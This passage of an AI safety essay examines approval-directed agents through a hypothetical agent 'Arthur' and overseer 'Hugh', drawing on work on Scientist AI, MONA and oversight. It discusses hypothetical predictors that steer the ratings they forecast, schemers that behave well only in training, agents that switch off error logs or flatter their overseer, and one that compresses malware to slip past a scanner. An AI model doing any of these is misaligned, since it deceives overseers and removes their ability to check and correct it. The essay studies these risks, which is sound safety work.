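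*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes a different error, optimistic inference, in which a calculation that assumes the goal will be reached also assumes the lucky events needed to reach it. Suppose Arthur has to get some papers to an inspector on time. The van has one route and arrives on time 40% of the time. Letters go through one of three sorting offices, and 30% of all letters arrive on time through each, for a total of 90%. A calculation based on the single most probable sequence of events ending in success favors the van, because 40% is more than 30%, even though the van doesn't arrive on time in 60% of cases.

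In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference. It has to sum over the probabilities of chance outcomes, maximize over the agent's actions, and let later actions respond to earlier events. The usual types of inference fail to do at least one of these. When outcomes are certain, finding the most probable way to succeed gives the same answer as planning. On 5,000 small random problems, an approximate version of their planning inference beat the other types when outcomes were very uncertain, but lost to exact versions of some of them when outcomes were nearly certain.

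*Planning as inference* therefore doesn't remove the difference between forecasting and choosing. A forecast can treat actions like any other unknown quantity, but a plan has to treat them as things the agent sets, and it also needs a preference. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) gets rid of the optimism by assigning a probability to each whole policy, a rule for acting in every situation, rather than to each sequence of events. A policy's probability rises with its expected return, so the most probable policy is the best one. This works because the researchers build the preference for high returns into the probabilities.

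### One added step

Forecasting consequences does differ in kind from choosing actions by them, but the difference lies in how the forecast is used. The 0.8 for restoring the backup is the same number whether it goes into a memo to Hugh or into a rule that picks a method. A system can therefore go from forecasting to choosing without learning anything new about the world, as long as something supplies a preference and makes the selection.

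For an approval predictor, the step from forecasting to choosing is very short, because its output already ranks the actions. A programmer needs only to add a rule that takes the top-rated action, and an approval-directed agent includes that rule by design. The defender's distinction between forecasting and choosing therefore defends only the predictor. Arthur as a whole needs another defence, such as the fact that it ranks actions by Hugh's judgement, though how much that helps once it always takes the top-rated action is a separate question.

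The step from forecasting consequences to choosing actions by them can happen outside the machine. Arbital notes that many proposals for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, involve asking the oracle for a plan that people then carry out. If Hugh asks which action a clerk probably took, given that the inspection went well, his question is factual. But if he then takes the action named in the answer, he and the machine have together chosen an action by its consequences.

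The claim that forecasting consequences and choosing actions by them differ only in how the forecast is used has one important exception. A forecast of what follows when other people act can be wrong about what follows when the system acts. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader who can tell when a share is about to rise. A predictor that learns only from her trades correctly predicts a profit whenever she buys. If it then trades for itself, it predicts a profit every time but makes one only half the time.

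Predicted approval can fail in the same way. Suppose the office clerk always phoned the tax office before deleting old records, and Hugh rated his deletions highly for that reason, but nobody logged the calls. A predictor trained on the clerk's work would predict high ratings for deletions, and Arthur would delete records without calling anyone. The added step needs a forecast that the predictor doesn't have.

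Training on the system's own actions can correct this. Douglas and colleagues trained a network on experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches and knew the whole code. The last five settings changed from game to game, and the network had no access to them. It learned to predict that the lock would open once those five switches had moved. After further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, their measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The equivalent for Arthur would be to collect Hugh's ratings of deletions that Arthur had made itself, so that the predictor learns from the results of Arthur's own choices.

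## Must an accurate predictor plan, and would training teach it to steer results?

If developers train Arthur's predictor on Hugh's ratings of Arthur's own actions, they can correct errors that it would otherwise keep making. But the predictor then affects the ratings it learns from next, because Arthur acts on its output. Training might favour predictors that change Hugh's ratings over predictors that only forecast them. Changing his ratings in any sophisticated way would take planning, and some researchers think predicting a thoughtful person well requires planning anyway.

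### Predicting someone who plans

Hugh plans when he considers an action at length. When he rates deleting the old financial records, for example, he has to work out that a call to the tax office would settle the matter. AI safety researchers disagreed early on about whether a program could predict the result of this planning without planning too.

A program could simulate Hugh's brain in enough detail that the simulated Hugh does the planning. It could infer what Hugh wants and do its own planning to work out what would achieve it. Or it could learn patterns from his past ratings, for example that he marks down anything he can't undo.

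Hugh rates the winning queen sacrifice 0.1 at a glance and 0.95 after several hours with a chess program. A predictor that has learned that he distrusts sacrifices will get the quick rating right but miss the considered one. A simulation would get both right, but it would have to include Hugh's hours of thought and the chess program. A predictor that infers that Hugh wants to win can search for the winning line itself, and will predict 0.95 if it finds that line.

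Simulating a person in full detail would take far too much computing power, so researchers who think that prediction requires planning set that option aside. They accept that learned patterns can predict quick judgements, and one rule of thumb holds that developers can directly train a network to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. But somebody who works on a question for two weeks keeps deciding what to think about next, such as which part to attempt first and when to abandon an idea. A program that predicts the answer must also choose which calculations to run, and if it breaks the problem into unhelpful pieces, it runs out of computing power before it makes progress. These researchers argue that a program that chooses well enough to predict the answer plans about as well as the person does, even if its intermediate steps look nothing like theirs.

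Sceptics reply that a program can learn to predict the weather without anyone building in a special ability to do so, and that predicting people who plan is no different. A model much cruder than a simulated brain can predict a lot of what a person does. People also plan with networks of neurons, so a network can evidently learn to plan.

The reply works against one version of the claim, that designers need a theory of good planning, including the right decision theory, before they can build a predictor of people who plan. Training can produce a skill that no designer understands. If a predictor gets Hugh's rating in Newcomb's problem wrong because it uses the wrong decision theory, further training will tend to favour a similar predictor that gets it right. But the reply doesn't show that the trained predictor won't plan. If planning improves its predictions, training may well produce a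 planner, which its designers will understand less well than one they had built by hand.

Whether Arthur must plan therefore depends on which of Hugh's ratings it predicts. It can probably predict quick ratings of familiar actions from patterns alone. To predict a rating that Hugh would reach only after hours of work on an unfamiliar problem, it probably has to choose its own calculations well, which is a form of planning. Richens and colleagues proved that competent agents contain world models, but their theorem leaves open whether those agents plan.

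### Good at planning, mediocre at reading the goal

A predictor that plans is safe if it is very accurate, because it will rate a bad plan as low as Hugh would. The danger is a predictor that plans well but is only moderately good at inferring what Hugh wants.

Suppose software in Hugh's office flags records that may contain errors. Hugh wants the records to be correct when the inspector arrives, and he gives high ratings to clean-ups that leave few flags. In every past case, Arthur removed flags by correcting records, so the ratings fit two explanations equally well: that Hugh wants correct records, or that he wants few flags. If the predictor learns the second explanation, this causes no problem until Arthur considers turning off the checking software. A predictor that plans well works out that this would remove every flag and predicts a very high rating, whereas a weaker planner might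 miss the connection.

Arthur then turns off the software, an action that Hugh would have rated close to 0. More examples of Hugh's ratings would help only if some of them distinguished the two explanations. If training produced the predictor's way of planning, the error is also hard to spot by looking inside the predictor.

### A separate approval for each internal step

If a predictor has internal goals, Christiano's remedy is to let approval govern its internal decisions too. *Abstract approval-direction* compares two ways of organising them. In the first, each internal decision serves the final action, so the system does whatever calculation leads it to the action a with the highest V(a). In the second, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options at that step as V ranks the final actions. Christiano prefers the second, as far as developers can manage it.

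Suppose Arthur is estimating how Hugh would rate deleting the records. Before it answers, it could reread Hugh's earlier ratings, look up the tax office's rules, or search Hugh's private letters. The letters might well produce the best estimate, and a system that cared only about the accuracy of its estimate would read them. If Arthur chooses the step by its own Vᵢ, it asks how Hugh would rate reading his letters for this purpose, and leaves them alone. (A system that serves the final action would also leave them alone if its designers counted the search as part of that action, and Christiano notes that they could count every internal decision this way.)

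Christiano argues in *Approval directed agents* that if the overseer, Hugh, is coherent, steps he rates highly will add up to behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity add up to behaviour that maximises it.

A program can't check every step for approval. To find out whether Hugh would approve of moving data from one place in memory to another, it has to move data, and it would then have to check that step too. Christiano answers that low-level steps happen because they are the next instruction in the code, or because a simple heuristic recommends them. The designers choose the instructions and heuristics so that the whole program does what Hugh would approve of.

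The system still makes forecasts under this remedy. Christiano describes Vᵢ as encoding information about the consequences of each internal action, so predicting Hugh's approval of a calculation requires some idea of what the calculation is useful for. But these forecasts cover a small step, and the system chooses among the options according to Hugh's preferences.

It may also be hard to build. Christiano notes that there is much more data showing that X leads to Y than showing that the user approves of X. But he thinks approval is sometimes easier to learn, and gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a heuristic that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. That works for choices a programmer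 can see and understand, but developers who train a large network end to end don't see its internal choices in this form. Christiano considers the extreme case, in which developers search among whole agents and judge them only by behaviour, and expects it to produce an agent that internally pursues whatever measure of approval-directedness the developers used.

Christiano also doubts that the internal decisions would do much harm even if they did serve the final action and relied on a poor theory of goal-directed behaviour, because V would give bad actions low scores. To do much harm, an internal mistake would have to cause irreversible trouble while the system was choosing a single action. His only example is extortion, in which somebody threatens a component, such as the one that manages memory, until it forgets a crucial fact. He does not take this possibility very seriously.

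The fallback depends on the scores being right. In the flagged-records case, the faulty planning happens inside the predictor that produces the scores, so turning off the software gets a high score and nothing corrects it. Internal approval helps here only if Hugh, or a good substitute for him, would have noticed at an earlier step that the predictor was looking for the action that would remove the most flags.

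### Would training for accuracy reward influence?

Even a predictor whose only goal is accuracy could be a problem if influencing what it predicts makes it more accurate. For example, a program scored on how well it predicts a camera's images would get the highest score by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever, because a blank picture is the easiest to predict.

Something similar can happen with approval. Suppose Hugh sees the predicted rating of each routine request before he approves or rejects it. When the screen shows 0.5, he decides for himself and approves half of the requests. When it shows 0.9, he mostly trusts it and approves nine out of ten. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. The table gives each prediction's error on ratings that developers collected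 while the screen showed 0.5, and on the ratings that result from showing that prediction.

| Prediction | Error on ratings collected earlier | Error on ratings it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A developer who trains on the earlier ratings will get a predictor that outputs 0.5. If the developer instead releases both versions and keeps the one that predicts Hugh better, that will be the one that outputs 0.9, even though it has led Hugh to stop thinking.

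Let D(q) be the ratings that result when predictor q is in use. Training on past data minimizes q's error on D(q₀), where q₀ is the predictor that was in use when developers collected the data. The dangerous kind of selection minimizes q's error on D(q), and only this kind rewards a predictor for changing the ratings.

Developers normally fit a predictor to past observations, which its forecasts cannot change, so many people doubt that training would teach it to steer results. Others think that past data gives too little protection. Training favours generality because it helps prediction, and a general predictor already makes thousands of small decisions, all tuned for accuracy, about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run. If it becomes capable enough to work out that its released forecasts affect events, it might also start influencing those events to make its forecasts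 more accurate. Past data would not reveal this, because during training such a predictor would give the same answers as a harmless one.

One weakness in this argument is that many other programs would also do well in training and misbehave afterwards. For example, a program could predict perfectly in training, then crash or show only a picture of a paperclip once in use. Anyone who expects training to produce a program that steers results needs a reason why it would produce that one rather than the others.

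Training also proceeds by small adjustments, so a perfect schemer, which always correctly identifies whether it is in training, would have to develop from an imperfect one that sometimes gets this wrong. The imperfect schemer would occasionally distort a forecast during training to influence events. This would make its forecasts less accurate, so training would remove the tendency. Training could in principle make the scheming more careful instead, but dropping the scheme seems much simpler than perfecting it. This seems right to me as a default expectation, though it is a guess about which change is simpler for training to make.

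### A planner that sees only its own calculation

Cohen and Hutter make a more detailed case against the worry in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They discuss programs that learn to imitate people, and an approval predictor is close to one, since people give the ratings it predicts. They point out that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a program that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. They then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

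One argument, attributed to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, builds on the idea that prediction requires planning. To predict well, a program needs a component that decides where to direct its attention, and that component's goal is an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control over the world and its resources, so on this argument the component will try to get control.

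Cohen and Hutter grant that such a component might exist and ask what it would believe about the effects of its own choices. Each choice starts a calculation that ends in a prediction, and nothing after that matters to the component's goal. A model in which its choices affect only the calculation therefore explains everything it has observed. A model in which they also affect the outside world needs an extra connection between those choices and the state of one particular computer on Earth, and the component has never observed that connection at work. If the component prefers simpler explanations, it will adopt the first model and have no reason to manipulate anyone.

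A critic could object that a program that knows enough about the world to predict people must also know that computers are part of it. Cohen and Hutter reply that knowledge of the world covers only the choices the program actually makes. To choose, it must add to that knowledge a forecast for every choice it could make.

Their argument is weaker when developers keep collecting ratings from a system in use. Earlier predictions then affect later ratings, as when approvals jumped after the screen began to show 0.9, so a model explains the data better if it connects the two. A component whose goal covers only the current prediction would then have a reason to learn this connection, though it would still gain nothing by using it to influence later ratings.

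Cohen and Hutter also reject the idea that a program able to simulate a planner would carry out the simulated plans. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and produces a list of actions. If a predictor works out which emails somebody would send to order computers, the emails are only values in its memory until something sends them. This defence mostly holds for Arthur too, because Arthur carries out the proposed action with the highest predicted rating, not the plans that the predictor simulates to estimate that rating.

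Cohen and Hutter's reply about hidden schemers adds to the point about small adjustments. During training, a schemer would be useful only for letting the part of the network that imitates people operate. A constant signal could do this equally well, so training should replace the schemer with a constant or put the schemer's part of the network to better use. They call this "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on how the network is built.

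### Training without regard to consequences

Developers could also try to make sure that training never rewards influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) sets out a design for this called Scientist AI. The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, along with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial beliefs and updating them on a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. Christiano's easiest version of an approval-directed agent relies on this type of question-answering system, so in principle Arthur could ask a Scientist AI how Hugh would rate each action.

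The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its released predictions. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. It also rules out selecting a predictor for effects that developers only predict or hope for.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues train it to answer questions of the form "how likely is this, if the system releases the answer q?" and to treat the release as an intervention, an action from outside. An intervention can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. In the example of the routine requests, the right answers are 0.5 if the screen shows 0.5 and 0.9 if it shows 0.9. Neither forecast feeds back into training as a reward.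 If developers later observe what happened, they may add it to the dataset for another training run as an ordinary observation.

Somebody must still decide which number to show Hugh. Bengio and colleagues ask for a number that remains correct after its release, which they write as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the released answer and "do" marks the intervention. Both 0.5 and 0.9 satisfy this, so accuracy can't decide between them. They leave the choice to program code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold, and require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. Some choosing by consequences therefore remains in the design, but in code that people can read.

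Formally, training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its counterpart under a rearrangement of possible futures in the same way. This must hold for every rearrangement that leaves the past and the probabilities in the initial beliefs unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin.

Bengio and colleagues use a marker that moves one step left or right each round to illustrate what this symmetry rules out. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for the chance of a step to the right is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore be perfectly accurate and still bring the marker to position 5, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this, because any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 when the marker is on the other side of 0. It could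 still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image.

They require the training process to be symmetric, but not the predictor, since any imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors. They also concede that this symmetry is hard to test from behaviour, and that the exact relation between the formal definition and the informal rule against rewarding consequences still has to be worked out.

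The podcast host Robert Wiblin compares the Scientist AI predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison fits most scientific questions better than approval, because a predicted rating can easily affect the rating Hugh gives, while a forecast has no effect on the weather.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could also produce a harmful predictor by accident, and the main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper limits the probability of this. The designers first name a harmful event, H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the log-odds of H, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. For example, if the chance of H is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it, the log-odds rise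 by about 0.69. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than the designers consider acceptable.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The networks that developers might start from before any training can be sorted into narrow bands by how badly they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training raises the share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most one time in a million.

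The proof is short. In each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. The substantive claim is that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is algebraic once one grants that C is limited.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C should also be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors. Training could increase their share only if danger happened to correlate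 with something that training does respond to.

This reasoning also applies if the predictor contains a planner. Bengio and colleagues treat errors from a hidden planner and errors from ordinary inaccuracy the same way, since both have to form the same rare pattern to cause H.

The figure for R that assumes independent errors is the weakest part of the argument. Bengio and colleagues call it illustrative and don't use it in the theorem. Errors often have a common cause. If 1% of the predictors in a band underestimate psychological harm whenever a message sounds kind, those predictors may make all 10,000 errors at once. R would then be at least 0.01, not 10 to the power of −20,000. With C equal to 100, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1.

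Common causes like this can also arise in training. Fein and colleagues found a preference for confident errors in reward models, which presumably no developer intended. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in an appendix, saying that their estimate of rarity can fail if predictors can vary freely in the directions of the harmful errors without scoring any worse.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

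The argument also requires that nobody chose the data or the initial beliefs to steer the result, and that the ideal reasoner the predictor approximates is itself safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that designers have to check or assume the second condition for each use, since many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect. The theorem measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs rather than the facts, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or groups of interacting predictors.

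Most importantly for Arthur, even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only his predictor, not the agents that developers build on top of it, such as Arthur. Bengio and colleagues expect such agents to exist. In response to the objection that a useful system must gather information and use tools, they assign those activities to the scaffold, but they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work.

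### Does ordinary reward-model training qualify?

Developers typically fit a reward model to a fixed set of ratings. If they then choose among saved versions by how well each predicts held-out ratings, no part of the process rewards the model for the effects of its scores. Such training meets the informal rule in Bengio and colleagues' paper but differs from the Scientist AI design in other ways. In particular, developers usually start from a network already trained to continue human text. Bengio and colleagues avoid this because such networks may pick up human drives along with human language.

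Developers train the chatbot differently from the reward model. They reinforce its answers for earning high scores from that model, and so for their expected effect on raters. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* objects that training a model to please amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. An approval-directed agent that looks up the predicted rating of each action avoids this second round of training, unless its developers replace the look-up with a network trained to score well.

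The answer for the reward model is more complicated if the developers gather new ratings from the deployed system every month and train a fresh predictor on them. Bengio and colleagues allow this, as long as the results of deployment enter only as observations for the next run. In the example of the routine requests, if the first predictor outputs 0.5, Hugh approves half of the requests in the new data, so its successor also outputs 0.5 and nothing pushes it towards 0.9. But if the first predictor outputs 0.9, perhaps because of a mistake in the original data, Hugh approves nine out of ten requests and the successor also outputs 0.9. Because each month's data is fixed before training, retraining doesn't reward a predictor for influencing Hugh, but it also can't remove influence that is already there.

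Training stops being consequence-invariant if the developers use live results to choose between predictors. If they try two versions on real users and keep the one that predicts new ratings better, or the one whose users give higher ratings, they are selecting a predictor for the effects of its deployment. In the example, they would select 0.9. Continuously updating one predictor on the ratings of its own output also breaks consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues rule out any loop in which a model's deployed outputs generate its training signal.

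Developers who retrain often may unintentionally end up close to such a loop. If each month's training starts from last month's network, training leaves alone the predictions that made themselves true, since they produced no error, and changes those that were wrong because they failed to influence Hugh. Over many months, the predictor will tend to keep the predictions that influence him. This involves no planning, and no one has rewarded influence as such, but the effect resembles the pseudoconsequentialism that Arbital describes in natural selection.

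Some of this is easy to prevent. Hugh can give his rating before he sees the prediction, so the number on the screen can't sway him. Developers can also choose between versions using ratings they collected before either was in use. It is harder to stop a year of living with the results of Arthur's choices from shifting Hugh's standards.

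## What is left of the difference once the top-rated action is taken?

Suppose the developers have solved the problems of training, so that Arthur's predictor reproduces Hugh's considered ratings and was never rewarded in training for influencing him. Arthur still acts by taking the highest-rated action. According to steps 4 and 5 of the objection, this means that Arthur as a whole chooses actions by their forecast results, just as a goal-directed agent does.

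### The same sum with Hugh's numbers in it

If Hugh rates strictly by the results he expects, Arthur takes the action that maximises

Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o).

A goal-directed agent with Hugh's beliefs and preferences would maximise the same sum, so it would take the same action as Arthur in every situation, except possibly when actions tie. Arthur selects the action, but the forecast and the preference come from Hugh's judgement. The objection is therefore right about the form of the choice.

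The equivalence holds even for long projects if the ratings are good enough, although Arthur picks one action at a time and never adds up later ratings. *MONA* proves this for an agent trained only on the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's approval. If that approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent could expect after the action, an agent that considers only the present step follows a policy that is optimal for the whole task.

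For example, suppose Arthur can spend Monday building an index of the archive, which gives a reward of −0.1 that day and makes a reward of 1 possible on Tuesday, or do nothing, which gives 0 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. If Arthur counts only Monday's reward, it does nothing. If Hugh adds an accurate estimate of Tuesday's reward to his Monday rating, the options score 0.9 and 0.5, and Arthur builds the index. Arthur still looks only at Monday's score, but it acts like a planner because that score now includes Tuesday's reward. A companion theorem shows that approval can be less than ideal and still be useful. If Hugh's estimate is the future reward that some expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

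Critics of myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by its own immediate rating, argue that the agent will learn to acquire money, access and spare time if its overseer rates actions by where they lead. These resources help with almost any project, so the overseer will approve of acquiring them. Defenders reply that Hugh would notice and object if Arthur started to take over the office. The critics answer that a designer could prevent this just as well by adding a penalty to an ordinary reward function, since for any approval feedback there is a reward that favours the same policy.

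The critics are right in principle. In practice, it matters that Hugh can judge a proposal when it comes up, while the author of a reward function has to think of it in advance. People are probably better at judging proposals than at anticipating them. But this advantage depends on Hugh understanding the proposal, so it disappears where Arthur knows something that Hugh doesn't.

### When Hugh and Arthur expect different results

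Arthur needs to free some disk space before the inspection. Assume Hugh's utility is 1 if the old records survive and 0 if they don't, so each expected utility is the probability that they survive. Arthur has three options.

Action X is to move the records to the storage firm that the office already uses. Hugh and Arthur both know the firm's patchy history and give the records a 0.7 probability of surviving. Action Y is to rewrite the archive in a compact format that Arthur devised. Arthur has tested it on copies and puts the probability at 0.95, but Hugh can't follow how the format works and puts it at 0.3. Action Z is to run a clean-up program from a well-known company. Hugh trusts the brand and puts the probability at 0.8. Arthur has read the program's error reports, which show that it damages files of this age, and puts it at 0.1.

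| Action | Hugh's rating, from his own forecast | Same values, Arthur's forecast | Hugh's rating if he hears Arthur's forecasts and believes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: usual storage firm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Y: Arthur's compact format | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Z: well-known clean-up program | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Action taken | Z | Y | Y |

An approval-directed agent takes Z, although its own records show that Z will probably destroy the files. An agent that applies Hugh's values to its own forecasts takes Y. So the two rules have the same form but can produce very different behaviour, and by Arthur's forecasts Z is worse than Y by 0.85.

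Part of that loss comes from missing the good action. If Z were not available, the approval-directed agent would take X and lose 0.25 compared with Y. Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second Go game against the champion Lee Sedol, is a famous example of an action like Y. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. *MONA* concedes that an agent trained on approval would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised the people who would have had to approve it.

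The other 0.6 comes from accepting the bad action, which discussions of approval-directed agents often give less attention than the loss of good ideas. Arthur will carry out a bad idea if the overseer likes it, whereas an overseer who only fails to see the point of good ideas makes Arthur ordinary.

The table favours the agent that uses its own forecasts in two ways. First, it gives that agent Hugh's exact values, which nobody knows how to specify. If the developers had told it to maximise free disk space instead, it would delete everything, while the approval-directed agent would still rate deletion close to 0. Second, the table assumes Arthur's forecasts are better than Hugh's. If Arthur's tests of the compact format were faulty and the true probability for Y were 0.3, the agent that trusts its own forecasts would still take Y, and Hugh would have been right to prefer X.

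The last column removes the difference by giving Arthur's information to Hugh, but this works only if Hugh believes it. Suppose he gives Arthur's forecast weight w and his own weight 1 − w. He then rates Y at 0.3 + 0.65w and Z at 0.8 − 0.7w. Z falls below X once w passes about 0.14, while Y doesn't overtake X until w passes about 0.62. A little trust in Arthur's warnings is therefore enough to rule out the bad action, but Hugh has to trust Arthur a good deal before Arthur can take the better one. These thresholds come from invented numbers, though something similar will happen wherever a familiar option rates only slightly below the attractive bad one.

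If Hugh trusts whatever Arthur forecasts, Arthur could get a rating of 1 for any action by forecasting success. It would do so if it chose its reports, like everything else, based on the resulting rating. The remedy in the last column therefore works only if something other than that rating determines what Arthur tells Hugh. *MONA* allows an agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warns that this makes one-step reward hacking more likely, where reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

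### What the agent gains by controlling

A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. Researchers study these incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram for Arthur's week, an arrow runs from Monday's action to the state of the office on Monday. Arrows run from that state to Monday's rating and to Tuesday's state, which leads to Tuesday's rating, and so on to the end of the task.

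*MONA* uses a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The diagram rules out a control incentive over a variable unless the arrows lead from the action, through that variable, to something that counts toward the system's score. Such a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* applies this to two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores Monday's action by the rewards for Monday and every later day. Every later state and reward lies on a path from the action to that score, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. *MONA*'s method scores Monday's action only by Monday's immediate reward and approval, so the agent has a control incentive over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but over nothing that comes afterwards. Monday's action still affects Tuesday's rating, but that rating doesn't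 count toward Monday's score.

Suppose that on Monday Arthur can either tidy the disk or tidy it and also switch off the error log. Hugh rates plain tidying 0.7 and tidying with the log switched off 0.65, since he sees no reason for the change. On Tuesday he rates the results, giving 0.6 if the log lists damaged files and 1 if there is no log. Over the two days, leaving the log on earns 1.3 and switching it off earns 1.65, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours switching it off. Training that scores Monday's action by Monday's rating alone favours leaving it on, even though Hugh never realised what the change was for.

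*MONA* describes a more serious case of the same kind. An agent in training to make money with a computer learns to send emails containing ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers use ordinary reinforcement learning and include the scanner's verdict in the reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained only on approval has no reason to learn this unless compressing the code looks like an improvement to the overseer. This is true even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a way to hide things.

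But under the theorem, the agent also gains by controlling the approval itself. According to *MONA*, the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will lead to desirable outcomes. In the office example, Arthur gains from making Z look good on Monday. If Hugh had rated switching off the log 0.75 on Monday because it made the screen less cluttered, both training methods would have favoured that action.

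For this reason the theorem can't guarantee that an agent never takes the first step of a longer trick. That step may earn a high immediate rating for some unrelated reason. *MONA* acknowledges this and adds that even the rule "a longer horizon brings more reward" has exceptions. In a three-step decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. The researchers argue that stumbling into a trick is much less dangerous than searching for one, because few real-world strategies look good, turn out badly and are easy to find by accident. This judgement is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

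The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A network may reason about the distant future for other reasons, such as its developers having given it a lasting character that leads it to pursue such tricks. *MONA* cites the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who doubts the value of short-sighted training partly because the trained system might learn to optimise on its own.

### Changing the rating and changing the world

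Arthur can raise Hugh's rating by improving the office or by changing what Hugh thinks. A goal-directed agent that aims to keep records safe gains only from improving the office. Whether an approval-directed agent also gains from changing what Hugh thinks depends on which rating it predicts and when Hugh gives it.

*MONA*'s agent learns to act from ratings that somebody actually enters, whereas the original Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts to maximise the reward it will receive and would seize control of that reward if it could. He argues that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", even if it learns that approval refers to whatever Hugh enters later, because it only ranks actions by what it expects him to enter.

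Much depends on how Arthur forms this expectation. Suppose Arthur could send Hugh a month of flattering reports. Hugh would rate the idea 0.2 today, but he would rate it 0.9 after a month of flattery. The best honest alternative rates 0.7. If Arthur forecasts Hugh's rating of each action separately, assuming each time that it has taken that action, the flattery scores 0.9 and Arthur chooses it. Arthur is then scoring actions higher for changing Hugh, as AIXI would.

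Christiano seems to imagine Arthur making a single forecast of the future and ranking all its actions by what Hugh says in it. If Arthur expects to be honest, the flattering reports score 0.2 and Arthur stays honest. But Christiano adds that the result depends on Arthur's predictions about itself, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. If Arthur instead expected to send the flattering reports, the forecast would contain a flattered Hugh, the reports would score 0.9, and Arthur would send them. Either expectation would prove correct, so Arthur can end up manipulating Hugh without trying to.

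It is safer to score a description of each action by Hugh's present judgement, as in Byrnes's brainwashing example. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* credits this framing to another researcher, Abram Demski, who compares it with an older technique. A machine that maximises the output of its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, may edit the formula to output a higher number, but one that evaluates plans with its present formula will reject that edit because it achieves nothing by that formula's standards.

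Byrnes thinks people already work somewhat like this. Someone who takes pride in honesty, partly because a person he admires values it, would love that person's approval but wouldn't want to win it with a lie, even one he was sure would succeed. As he makes the plan, he imagines the admired person being appalled by it. The example suggests a capable mind can let an imagined judge evaluate its plans. But the imagined judge rejects the lie because he recognises it as a lie, whereas nothing about Z appals Hugh, so Z passes this kind of evaluation.

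The description of an action can still influence the overseer. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that approval-directed systems have an incentive to manipulate ratings only when their actions are shown to a human, not when they are carried out. This greatly reduces the incentive, since a proposal to bribe Hugh gets no benefit from the bribe. But Christiano accepts that the system may select actions so that merely viewing them distorts the overseer's judgement, and that some researchers consider this a reason to abandon the approach.

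### Does taking the maximum bring the danger back?

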